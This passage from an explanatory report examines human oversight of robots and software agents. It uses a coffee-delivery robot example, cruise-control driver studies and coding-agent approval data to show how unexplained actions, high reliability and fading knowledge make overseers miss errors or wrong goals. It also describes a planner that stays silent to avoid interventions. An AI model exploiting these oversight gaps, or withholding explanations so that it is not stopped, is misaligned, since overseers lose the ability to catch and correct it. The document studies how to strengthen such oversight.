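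Greater reliability can also make an outdated belief last longer. In the worked example, a player who kept the old rule after the incompatible update would run into a new error about once every seven boxes. Suppose the coffee robot fails on one trip in a hundred, and its overseer watches 23 percent of trips, the rate at the highest level of trust in the coffee game. The overseer would see a failure about once in 435 trips. At ten trips a week, the overseer would wait about ten months to see where the new robot goes wrong.

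## Telling an error from an unfamiliar but correct action

An overseer who is watching when the coffee robot makes a mistake still has to recognize it as one. If the robot has spent months doing odd things that turned out well, another odd action may not look like a mistake. Researchers have hardly tested this with physical robots, so most of the evidence comes from drivers and people who supervise software agents.

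### Surprise as an alarm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, based on the same theory as the sensitivity score for drivers' knowledge. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong, and can fail because the cues aren't available or because they don't notice them.

Suppose every action the overseer watches causes some amount of surprise, and the overseer stops the robot when the surprise passes a threshold, c. Stopping an error is a hit, and stopping a good action is a false alarm. If surprise follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 for errors and for good actions, the two rates are:

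H = 1 − Φ(c − μ_E)

F = 1 − Φ(c − μ_G)

The overseer stops a share H of watched errors and a share F of watched good actions. The average surprise is μ_E for errors and μ_G for good actions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The numbers in this example are invented. While the robot still behaves as expected or explains itself, its good actions have an average surprise of 0 and its errors an average of 2. The overseer is willing to stop 5 percent of good trips by mistake, so she stops any trip with a surprise above about 1.64. At that threshold, she catches about 64 percent of errors.

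Now the robot starts following its optimal plans without explaining them, and the average surprise of its good actions rises to 1, while that of its errors stays the same. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, the overseer has to raise the threshold to about 2.64, and then catches only 26 percent of errors.

An overseer who keeps the same threshold would still catch 64 percent of errors, but would also stop 26 percent of good trips. If one trip in a hundred contains an error, about one stop in nine was justified while the robot explained itself. Now only one in 41 is, and few people would keep stopping the robot when they are so rarely right.

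Watching less often reduces the share further. This table combines the example with the monitoring rates from the coffee game at the lowest and highest levels of trust:

| Average surprise of good actions | Errors caught when watching 72% of trips | Errors caught when watching 23% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 15% |
| 1 | 19% | 6% |

These are errors that the overseer catches in the act. Someone who isn't watching will still notice if the coffee never arrives.

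The example assumes that errors stay as surprising as they were, which may not be true. People probably become less surprised by an odd action as they see it repeated, as Sreedharan and colleagues expect. If the overseer gets used to only this one shortcut, good actions become less surprising and errors become easier to distinguish from them again. But someone who gets used to odd behavior in general will also be less surprised by errors. For example, an overseer who no longer reacts when the robot enters one closed passage may not react when it enters a different one by mistake. If average surprise falls by the same amount for good actions and errors, the overlap between them doesn't change.

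A mistaken understanding of the robot can also make an error look normal. Suppose a fault deletes the shortcut from the robot's map, so the robot goes back to the long route and wastes 6 units on every trip. An overseer who has always believed the passage is closed would see nothing odd about this.

### A slip, a false belief and a wrong goal

Some errors are obvious to anyone, while others are visible only to a person who understands the robot. If the robot clips a door frame and spills the coffee, it has made a mistake in execution. The overseer can recognize this without understanding how the robot makes decisions, because no sensible plan would include spilling the coffee.

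A robot's wrong belief about the world is harder to spot. In the earlier example of a passage that someone locked overnight, the trip looks like a successful shortcut until the robot reaches the door. An overseer who knows about the lock but has seen many unexplained shortcuts work may assume the robot has newer information.

A robot with a wrong goal can plan and act without mistakes and still do something the overseer doesn't want. Suppose the installer set the robot to minimize delivery time, but the office staff want their coffee delivered without disturbing anyone. On most mornings, the fastest route disturbs nobody, so the robot would do the same thing under either goal.

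The overseer can't learn which goal the robot has by watching more of these trips, just as more watching couldn't show why the robot used the only closed passage on its rounds. Each delivery still raises their trust. In the signal detection example, the robot's actions under the wrong goal would be exactly as surprising as those under the right one, so the overseer would stop 5 percent of them, the same as the false alarm rate.

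An overseer can tell the two goals apart only when they call for different actions. One morning, for example, the fastest route runs through a room where people are meeting, and the robot drives through it. Even then, an overseer used to odd but successful trips could still assume something innocent, such as that the robot's calendar showed the room as free. Earlier explanations could have helped if they had included the robot's reasons, because the overseer might have noticed that the robot always mentioned time and never people. Explanations that only corrected the overseer's map would not have revealed the wrong goal.

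*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a similar problem with software agents. A person who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal, and serious failures can follow when its actions depart from what the person wanted. Passi and Singh conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that effective oversight has four components, including adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do.

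People often miss faults when the results look good. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

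Participants found and fixed these silent defects in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the required check, but often what they did could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, checks aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, though in five of those participants didn't realize what the evidence meant.

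Ignoring a refund results from a faulty rule rather than a wrong goal, but a wrong goal could stay hidden in the same way, because the robot would still act correctly in the usual cases. Finding a wrong goal takes a test in which it would lead to a different action than the right goal would, and an overseer who watches routine deliveries doesn't choose which situations the robot faces.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that an overseer who knows the job well can catch some errors by judging the work, even without being able to predict how the machine does it.

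### Drivers who knew what the car would miss

*The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020), a simulator study of 78 drivers, offers evidence that understanding a machine helps people step in. The researchers used a short quiz about adaptive cruise control to split the drivers into a "strong" and a "weak" group of 39 each. They then gave the strong group a detailed account of what the system could and couldn't do, and told the weak group little more than how to operate it. On a test before the main drive, the strong group answered 93 percent correctly and the weak group 66 percent. On questions about the system's limitations, the scores were 92 and 47 percent.

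During a drive of about 40 minutes, each driver met three hazards that the cruise control did not detect. In two of them, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed an obstacle, first a slow motorcycle and later a work zone. In the third, the car ahead drifted toward the shoulder. The driver's car sped up to its set speed of 70 mph, as if the road were clear, in the motorcycle and drifting-car events.

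Drivers in the strong group were more likely to switch off the cruise control for the motorcycle. The two groups were equally likely to do so in the other two events, and almost everyone did at the work zone. But among the drivers who switched it off, those in the weak group took longer to do so in all three events and came closer to the hazard. The difference in distance was statistically significant (p = 0.04), while the difference in time was marginal (p = 0.07). Five of the eight collisions were in the weak group.

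In *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues attribute the weak group's delays to uncertainty about how the system would behave. This fits the differences between the events, since a work zone looks dangerous to anyone, but a motorcycle ahead seems safe to a driver who thinks the car will slow down for it. Understanding the system seems to matter most when the danger isn't obvious from the road.

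Drivers with higher test scores tended to switch off the system faster, but the correlations ranged only from −0.31 to −0.36, so knowledge accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in reaction time. Before the training, 18 people in the strong group had already driven a car with adaptive cruise control, compared with three in the weak group, and some of the strong group's advantage may have come from that experience.

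In another event, the cruise control did detect a slow car ahead and began to brake. Drivers in the strong group again switched the system off more often, and 16 of the 25 drivers who left it on were in the weak group. The strong group may have been readier to intervene (a lower threshold, in signal detection terms) as well as better at recognizing errors. The researchers could not say that either response was safer in this event, because a driver who left the system on might end up far slower than the surrounding traffic. Counting how often each group switched the system off during normal driving would have helped to separate readiness to intervene from skill at recognizing errors.

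Understanding may also affect how much attention people pay. *Advanced vehicle technology* (2021), which also reports on 78 drivers in a simulator, found that those with a more accurate understanding of the cruise control looked at the road more often early in the drive. The difference shrank as the drivers used the system more. The better-informed drivers may have relaxed, or the others may have become more careful.

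Watching the road isn't always enough either. Gaspar and his colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Victor and colleagues with a more highly automated car. Some drivers looked at an object in the road several seconds before hitting it but did nothing, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

The later six-month study of new cruise control owners, described above, ended with the same simulator drive. Its full report, *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), found that knowledge test scores did not predict how quickly the 27 owners who completed the drive responded to the motorcycle (p = 0.12), the work zone (p = 0.89) or the drifting car (p = 0.90).

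The researchers think the sample was probably too small, which is plausible. If the true correlation were about −0.35, as in the first study, a test with 27 people would detect it less than half the time. When they combined the owners with the drivers from the first study, people with higher scores tended to respond faster in all three events. But this doesn't independently confirm the first result, because the combined data include the drivers who produced it.

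The owners responded to the drifting car faster than the weak group had, and about as fast as the strong group. They responded to the motorcycle significantly more slowly than the strong group. Six months of driving seems to have prepared them better for the drifting car than for the motorcycle.

The cruise control made real errors in these experiments, and drivers' knowledge of it somewhat affected how they responded. However, the differences in knowledge came from training and earlier experience, not from drivers losing an accurate understanding of the system after it stopped explaining itself.

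### The first failure of a reliable machine

An overseer may also miss an error because errors have become rare. Researchers call it "complacency" when a person monitors an automated system less than they should and performance suffers as a result. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire for measuring it, complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment the paper describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

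Reviews offer several reasons. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people can't sustain close attention for hours, and that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes older work in which people gave less attention to the parts of a task that a machine handled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a capable system gradually wears down the skills a person needs to step in. People are then least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where they are most needed.

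Some of this decline in vigilance is reasonable. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that minimizes the expected cost of mistakes:

c = (μ_G + μ_E) / 2 + ln(B) / (μ_E − μ_G)

B = [P(good action) / P(error)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error]

Suppose a missed error is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and the average surprise is 0 for good actions and 2 for errors. If one trip in a hundred contains an error, the best threshold is about 1.8, and an overseer who watches every trip catches 58 percent of errors. If the robot improves until only one trip in a thousand contains an error, the best threshold rises to about 3.0, and the overseer catches only 17 percent.

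By the definition above, this overseer isn't complacent, because they are making the best choice given the consequences. They also miss fewer errors, fewer than one per thousand trips compared with about four before. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't by itself show that oversight has become worse.

But it becomes a serious problem when the robot's correct actions are surprising too. With averages of 1 and 2 and an error on one trip in a hundred, even the best threshold catches only about 14 percent of errors. With an error on one trip in a thousand, the best threshold is so high that the overseer would almost never stop the robot. Greater reliability and poorer understanding each worsen the other's effect on detection.

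The first failure is especially hard to recognize because the overseer has not yet learned to expect it. The drivers who had read an idealized description of their cruise control were in this position until they first experienced a problem.

What people learn from a failure may also fade quickly. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers call this suggestive, since only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Overall, participants resolved silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one (39 and 40 percent).

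If the effect is real, the coffee robot's overseer would be in the less watchful state for nearly every failure, because a robot that fails once in a hundred trips usually has dozens of good trips between failures.

Trust may be a poor guide to when to pay closer attention. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants used an automated aid whose reliability changed during the experiment. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability and did not follow the later changes, even though they got immediate feedback on their performance. An overseer might likewise trust the coffee robot just as much after a bad update.

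People can also be too suspicious. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect. After an obvious failure, overseers might stop many good trips before returning to their old habits.

### Approving and interrupting software agents

The Claude Code study mentioned earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), shows how people's supervision of a software agent changes with experience. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it run without asking. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people with about 750 sessions.

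Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets the rise as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users intervene better even though they watch less closely.

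The figures are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. A new user who reviews each action before it runs can stop a mistake by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once the agent runs without asking for approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people caught no more errors. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have supervised the agent differently from the start.

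Many interruptions had little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), but in 17 percent they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help to continue alone or had changed their minds.

The study did not measure which errors experienced users missed, so it cannot show whether they intervene better. A small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did measure missed errors, and people who reported more experience with AI agents were no better at catching silent defects than people with less. Its tasks were short and artificial, so experience might help more on a person's own projects, but the result does not support the view that experienced users intervene better.

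Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated checker would replace most requests for approval. It also reported more worrying evidence: users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to carry out an action, though they rejected 39 percent of its proposed plans. That approval rate could be appropriate if nearly all the requests were harmless, so the company also tested whether people noticed a dangerous one.

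An outside firm recruited 1,053 professional testers and told them they were joining a coding study, but not which behavior it measured. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of the commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

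This finding comes closest to directly linking a run of uneventful actions to a missed error. But the drop could also be due to tiredness, or to impatient testers moving through requests faster and so reaching higher request counts. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less about damage to it. The announcement doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands at each stage, so they could have become worse at recognizing danger or just less willing to refuse anything. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in comparing the testers with its automated checker, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

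Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes how the habit can form. A writer testing Claude Code often didn't understand what the agent was trying to do or why, grew tired of approving commands, and began giving it blanket permission for many of the common ones. This is one person's account, but it resembles the coffee errand in that unexplained actions did no obvious harm and checking then declined.

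Requests to a software user also differ from a robot's actions because each request stops the work until the user decides, while a delivery robot carries on unless someone intervenes. People who miss dangerous commands when asked about them directly might miss even more errors when nothing prompts them to look. But a robot driving into a meeting is easier to understand than a line of code.

### The link nobody has tested

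No study described here directly tests whether unexplained successes make people miss later errors. The coffee experiment couldn't test this because the robot's map was correct, so anyone who stopped the robot on the shortcut was raising a false alarm.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites earlier research suggesting that people are more likely to become complacent with highly reliable systems when nobody explains the systems' behavior. That supports the concern about silent robots, but complacency includes watching too little. The people in that research may have missed errors because they weren't looking, not because they could no longer tell errors from correct actions.

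A direct test would show two groups the same robot making the same odd but correct choices, and explain those choices to only one group. Both groups would then spend the same amount of time watching a mixture of new errors and new correct actions. If the group without explanations caught fewer errors but raised false alarms at the same rate, the cause would be poorer understanding. If it also raised fewer false alarms, its members might just have become less willing to intervene.

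The group with explanations might not do better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of software agents. When a display listed and summarized the agent's steps, people missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

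## Measuring the gap and deciding when to correct it

An overseer whose understanding of the coffee robot is out of date is unlikely to notice, because the coffee keeps arriving. Someone has to test what the overseer believes, then judge whether the gap is large enough to justify an interruption.

### Completeness, correctness and confidence

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainability on the Users' Mental Models of Robots* (Gebellí, Ros and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for testing a person's understanding of a robot. It divides that understanding into completeness, or how much of the robot's features and behavior the person knows about, and correctness, or how accurate that knowledge is. Each has a real value and a perceived value, which reflects what the person thinks they know.

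To find the perceived values, researchers ask the person about many aspects of the robot and accept "not known" as an answer. Perceived completeness is the share of aspects the person claims to know, and perceived correctness is their average self-rating on those aspects. Researchers find the real values by testing what the person actually knows. Gebellí and colleagues recommend measuring as often as possible, and at least before the robot starts work, at the end, and before and after any long break.

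Measuring completeness separately from correctness helps identify the cause of drift. Suppose the overseer should know ten facts about the coffee robot. In March they have beliefs about eight, and seven of those beliefs are right.

| What happens by September | Facts with a belief | Right beliefs | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 7 | 80% | 88% |
| The overseer forgets two facts they had right | 6 | 5 | 60% | 83% |
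| An update makes three right beliefs false | 8 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| The overseer draws a wrong conclusion about a ninth fact | 9 | 7 | 90% | 78% |

Forgetting mainly lowers completeness, while updates and wrong conclusions lower correctness. A test that only counted right answers would miss the wrong conclusion altogether.

How much a person needs to know about a robot depends on their role. In the researchers' example of a security robot, visitors need only a rough idea of what it can do, while guards must know how to command it, interpret its alarms and help it recover from failures. The coffee robot's overseer is more like a guard. Defining what a role requires also shows which losses to ignore, such as forgetting the name of the robot's charging dock.

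The 2024 framework included no data. It predicted that people would at first overestimate their understanding, and that their estimates would then fall until they were accurate.

### Five weeks with a hospital robot

The same group then ran a field study in which people's estimates of their own understanding rose. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a rehabilitation unit where a robot patrolled the patients' rooms and alerted staff when it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open.

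Staff answered a questionnaire before and after a hands-on tutorial, then weekly for five weeks. Six multiple-choice questions asked what the robot would do or how it worked, and staff rated how sure they were of each answer. The researchers separated features each person could have learned about from those nobody had disclosed to them. Staff could learn from the tutorial, by working near the robot, or by pressing an "explain me more" button when the robot raised an alert.

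The tutorial made people more confident even about features it didn't cover. Among the 19 who answered both before and after it, average confidence about those features rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their test scores on the same features went from 0.24 to 0.30, which was not a significant change.

Over the following weeks, people who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app were more confident about undisclosed features (a correlation of 0.30) but scored lower on them (−0.40). For features they could have learned about, hours of use correlated strongly with confidence (0.62) but not significantly with scores (0.10).

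This is the most direct evidence so far from a working robot that understanding can get worse with use, but it is limited. Staff scored an average of about 0.20 on undisclosed features in the first week, which is what they would get by guessing among five options, so they had almost nothing to forget. They probably replaced guesses with firm but mistaken ideas. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot did not behave as people intuitively expected, and that nothing corrected their beliefs.

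There are other reasons for caution:

- For someone who had attended the tutorial and worked near the robot, at most two of the six questions still counted as undisclosed. Anyone who requested the relevant explanation left that group, so the heavy users who remained may have been the less curious ones.
- The correlation used 67 questionnaires from no more than 31 people, and it partly compares different people with each other. When the researchers compared staff by weeks worked instead, scores on undisclosed features hardly differed (0.20 in the first week and 0.17 after at least a month).
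- The questions had no "don't know" option, so the scores can't separate completeness from correctness.

The robot also kept offering explanations throughout the study. The results therefore show that confidence and understanding can diverge, but not what happens when a trusted robot stops explaining itself.

### Which measures can reveal drift

Any measure has to be repeated with the same people to reveal drift, and some would miss it even then.

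| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | Changes in what the person expects the robot to do | People can be right for the wrong reason, and old questions miss new tasks |
| Questions about limitations | Fading knowledge of rare problems | People may know a limitation and still not act on it |
| Self-rating | Changes in confidence | Confidence can rise while test scores fall |
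| Trust questionnaire | Changes in how far the person expects success | Trust can stay high while knowledge fades |

Only prediction tests and questions about limitations compare the person's beliefs with the robot itself. They work best together, because predictions about ordinary situations rarely involve the limitations that matter most. Self-ratings are useful alongside a test score, because a mistaken overseer who is confident needs correcting more urgently than one who would check.

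The road experiment by Beggiato and colleagues showed that trust questionnaires can't measure this gap, but researchers still rely heavily on people's opinions of robots. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reviews robots that reason about people's beliefs, and several of the studies it covers measured whether people found these robots helpful or trustworthy.

What people say about a robot may not match how they treat it. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which participants carried out irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it as less reliable. They recommend asking people to estimate specific limits, such as the robot's success rate or sensing range, and comparing the answers with measured values. Overestimates and underestimates should stay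 separate. If one overseer overestimates the coffee robot's obstacle-detection range by two meters and another underestimates it by two meters, their average error is zero, but the first overseer risks a collision.

A short test can easily miss drift. Suppose an overseer predicts 90 percent of the robot's actions correctly in January and 60 percent in June. If passing requires eight right answers out of ten, the overseer would fail 7 percent of the time in January and 83 percent in June. If passing requires two out of three, they would fail only 35 percent of the time in June.

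Testing also changes the understanding it measures, because people learn from tests, especially when they find out the right answers. The understanding of an overseer tested every month may drift less than that of one who is never tested. A company could estimate the effect by testing some overseers monthly and others only at the end of the year.

### Estimating what the overseer believes

A robot can also use test answers to keep an estimate of the person's model of it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a delivery robot for which crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps. It will make a two-step detour to avoid the mud, but not a four-step one.

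The person doesn't know this number, so the robot's software keeps many guesses about what they might believe, each with a weight. When the person sees the two-step detour, the software lowers the weight of guesses in which the penalty for mud is close to zero. The robot then asks the person to predict its path somewhere else. If they predict a four-step detour, the software shifts weight toward guesses in which the penalty is too high, and the robot shows another example to correct that mistake.

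In a user study, this method reduced the regret in people's predictions by 43 percent compared with a baseline. Regret is how much worse the predicted path is than the robot's best path.

An answer to a test is better evidence than the fact that the robot explained something. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimate, treats a demonstration as evidence of what the learner is expected to know and a test answer as evidence of what they do know. The kitchen assistant in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* has only the weaker kind. It adds a fact to its record of the user's knowledge after explaining it, then lowers the probability that the user still knows it by a forgetting curve:

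P = e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the explanation, and λ is a forgetting rate that the designers choose. If λ is 0.01 per day, the probability is 74 percent after 30 days and 17 percent after 180. The designers avoided regular tests because frequent questions interrupt people.

Interventions are another source of information, and they don't require extra questions. *MILE* models the decision to step in as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do:

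P(intervention) = Φ(V_own − V_expected − k)

V_own is the value of the person's own choice, V_expected is the average value of what they think the robot will do, and k reflects the effort of stepping in. As before, Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. If V_own exceeds V_expected by 2, the person steps in 84 percent of the time when k is 1 and 16 percent of the time when k is 3.

The method uses a record of interventions to estimate what the person wants and what they expect. In a test with ten people supervising a real robot arm, it predicted interventions better than a neural network without such a model of the person. The software uses the estimate of the person's expectations only during training, but a robot could keep it to decide when to explain.

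However, people often intervene for reasons that reveal little about their model of the robot. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for clear signs such as the robot stopping, while some experienced operators also stepped in because the robot was inefficient. The coffee robot moving smoothly through a closed passage shows no such sign, so an overseer might leave it alone even if they think it is badly wrong.

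A stop button provides even less information than a correction, because it shows that the person objected but not what they expected instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) finds that robots trained only to avoid interventions perform worse as the interventions become less informative.

The estimate doesn't have to cover every movement. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, assume that people think in broad patterns, such as "it is merging" or "it is staying in its lane". Their software sorts recent movements into a few patterns and predicts from those. In a driving scene and on an obstacle course, its output matched people's predictions more closely than earlier methods did. But it learns the patterns from what robots actually did, so it represents an observer whose knowledge is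 rough but up to date, rather than an overseer who missed the shortcut that the robot discovered in April.

### When nobody objects

The overseer usually doesn't intervene, and the lack of intervention is easy to misread because it may mean either that the overseer expected the robot's action or that nobody was watching.

*MILE* treats the absence of an intervention as a sign that the robot's action was good enough. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest estimating which movements people expect by a similar route:

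P(movement is expected) ∝ P(movement in human demonstrations) × P(no intervention)

Movements that nobody corrected then count as evidence of what people expect. This is reasonable in a training session, where someone watches every attempt, but not with a trusted robot that people have stopped watching.

Suppose the coffee robot takes the shortcut without explaining it, and there is an even chance that the overseer knows the passage is open. An overseer who doesn't know would stop the robot on 80 percent of the trips they watch, but one who knows would never stop it. The table shows the probability that the overseer knows, given that nobody has stopped the robot on any trip so far. The two middle rows use the monitoring rates that Zahedi and Sreedharan fitted for the lowest and highest levels of trust. The other numbers are invented.

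| Share of trips watched | After one trip | After five trips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | more than 99.9% |
| 72% | 70% | 99% |
| 23% | 55% | 74% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

If the robot's software wrongly assumes that someone watches every trip, then after five trips its estimate of the probability that the overseer understands the shortcut will be close to 100 percent, while the true probability may still be 50 percent. The error also reinforces itself. A robot that treats silence as understanding has no reason to explain, and successful trips that the overseer doesn't watch raise trust, which leads the overseer to watch even less.

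The software should therefore count only the trips that someone watched. It could record whether the overseer had the video feed open, or track where they were looking, but neither would show that they were following what happened. *Attune* (2026) describes a tool for studying the attention of people who watch several robots on a screen. Participants watched a robot steadily when they could tell what it was trying to do, but their gaze became passive when they couldn't. So an overseer's choice not to intervene may be the weakest evidence of understanding when the robot's behavior is hardest to follow. Asking the overseer to predict the robot's next turn would be more reliable.

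### Correcting on a fixed schedule

The simplest timing rule is to correct the overseer's model at regular intervals. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders of this kind for drivers, and pilots take recurrent training in which they practice emergencies they may never face in service.

The best interval depends on what a correction costs and how quickly the overseer's model becomes harmful. As an illustration, suppose each correction costs c and restores the model completely. The expected loss is then zero at first and grows by a each day, so after t days it is a × t per day. If the interval is T days, the average cost per day is:

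Cost per day = c / T + a × T / 2

The first term falls as corrections become rarer, and the other grows. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c / a)

With c = 10 and a = 0.2, the best interval is √100, or 10 days, and the average cost is 2 units per day. Correcting every 5 days or every 20 days raises the cost by only a quarter, to 2.5 units per day, so getting the interval somewhat wrong does little harm. This is reassuring because no study has measured the value of a for a robot's overseer.

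If interrupting other work adds 30 units to each correction, c becomes 40 and the best interval doubles to 20 days. Giving the correction at a shift change, when it interrupts nothing, would bring the interval back to 10 days and halve the average cost.

The risk also differs from fact to fact. Suppose nine tenths of the growth in expected loss comes from the overseer forgetting that the robot can't detect glass doors, and one tenth from forgetting about the open passage. If the correction splits into two messages that each add 5 units of loss, it is best to repeat the warning about glass doors about every 7 days and the message about the passage about every 22. This reduces the average total loss from 2 to about 1.8 units per day.

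Some facts aren't worth repeating at all. The loss stops growing once the overseer has completely forgotten the fact, although the formula has it growing forever. Suppose that the loss from forgetting where the robot parks levels off at 0.05 units a day, and that the memory fades by the forgetting curve above with λ = 0.01. One reminder then saves at most 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 units over all the days that follow, but giving it uses up 10 units.

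### Correcting when something happens

A schedule works poorly when the gap grows suddenly. If an update changes the robot's routes on a random day, an overseer who gets a correction every ten days will have an outdated model for five days on average. A correction triggered by the update would avoid this delay.

Another good time to correct the gap is just before a rare situation. Suppose the coffee robot visits the new wing, with its glass doors, once a month. A warning every ten days uses 30 units a month, and the latest one is on average five days old when the robot visits. One warning just before the robot sets off uses 10 units and is still recent when it arrives.

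A failed prediction test can also trigger a correction, as in the study by Lee and colleagues. Only this trigger responds to what the overseer believes, so it can catch a wrong conclusion nobody anticipated. A failed test may also reveal that the robot is wrong. For example, if the overseer predicts the long route because someone locked the passage last night, the robot's map needs correcting.

Triggers designed for other kinds of work may not suit an overseer. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) compares explanations based on an estimate of the user's mental state with explanations triggered when the user has been inactive for a while. Inactivity is a reasonable sign that someone sharing the work is having difficulty, but an overseer may do nothing for hours because everything is going well.

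The main weakness of triggers is that something has to detect them. A robot that can't detect glass doors won't notice that it is approaching one, so the trigger would have to come from the delivery order or the building plan. A shortcut the robot learned by itself may not register as an update. It therefore seems best to rely on triggers for known changes and risks, and to add an occasional prediction test to catch the rest. This judgment is based on how the rules work, since none of these studies compared them over months with people overseeing a robot.

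### Adding the overseer's model to the planner

Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner could also choose when to explain if it tracked more than trust. The smallest useful change would be to add a variable to its state for whether the overseer knows that the passage is open. An explanation would set this variable to "yes", and after each trip it would return to "no" with some probability, to represent forgetting.

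In the earlier coffee example, a silent shortcut costs 9.3 units on average at the highest level of trust. If the overseer knows about the passage, it costs 6. Suppose an explanation costs 8 units. The existing planner compares 9.3 with 6 + 8 = 14 and stays silent. The extended planner would count the 3.3 units that the explanation saves on every trip until the overseer forgets it, so explaining pays off from the third trip. Over ten trips, it costs 68 units in total, compared with about 93 for silence. (This leaves out the effects on trust.)

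The calculation grows quickly with the number of facts. With 20 facts that an overseer may or may not know, there are more than a million combinations, each with four possible levels of trust. The robot also can't observe what the overseer knows, so it would have to estimate this from indirect evidence, as it might with trust. A practical version would probably track only a few facts that matter for safety or change the robot's route.

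Even this planner would undervalue an informed overseer if it assumed, like the original, that the robot's model is correct. Under that assumption, every stop is a mistake, and informing the overseer helps only by making these mistakes less frequent, which is where the 3.3 units come from. An overseer who never watches never stops the robot, so the planner would assign no value to informing that person.

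If the robot can be wrong, an informed overseer can also catch its errors. Suppose one trip in a hundred contains an error that causes a loss of 1,000 units unless someone stops it. In the earlier signal detection example, the overseer caught 64 percent of the errors they watched while the robot explained itself, and 26 percent after it stopped. If the overseer watches a random 23 percent of trips, the higher catch rate saves an average of about 0.9 units per trip.

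Knowing the robot's weaknesses can help much more by showing the overseer which trips to watch. Suppose all the errors happen on trips that pass a glass door, which make up a fifth of all trips. An informed overseer could watch all of those without watching more trips overall, and would catch 64 percent of errors instead of 6 percent. That is worth about 5.8 units per trip, more than the 3.3 that the planner counts.

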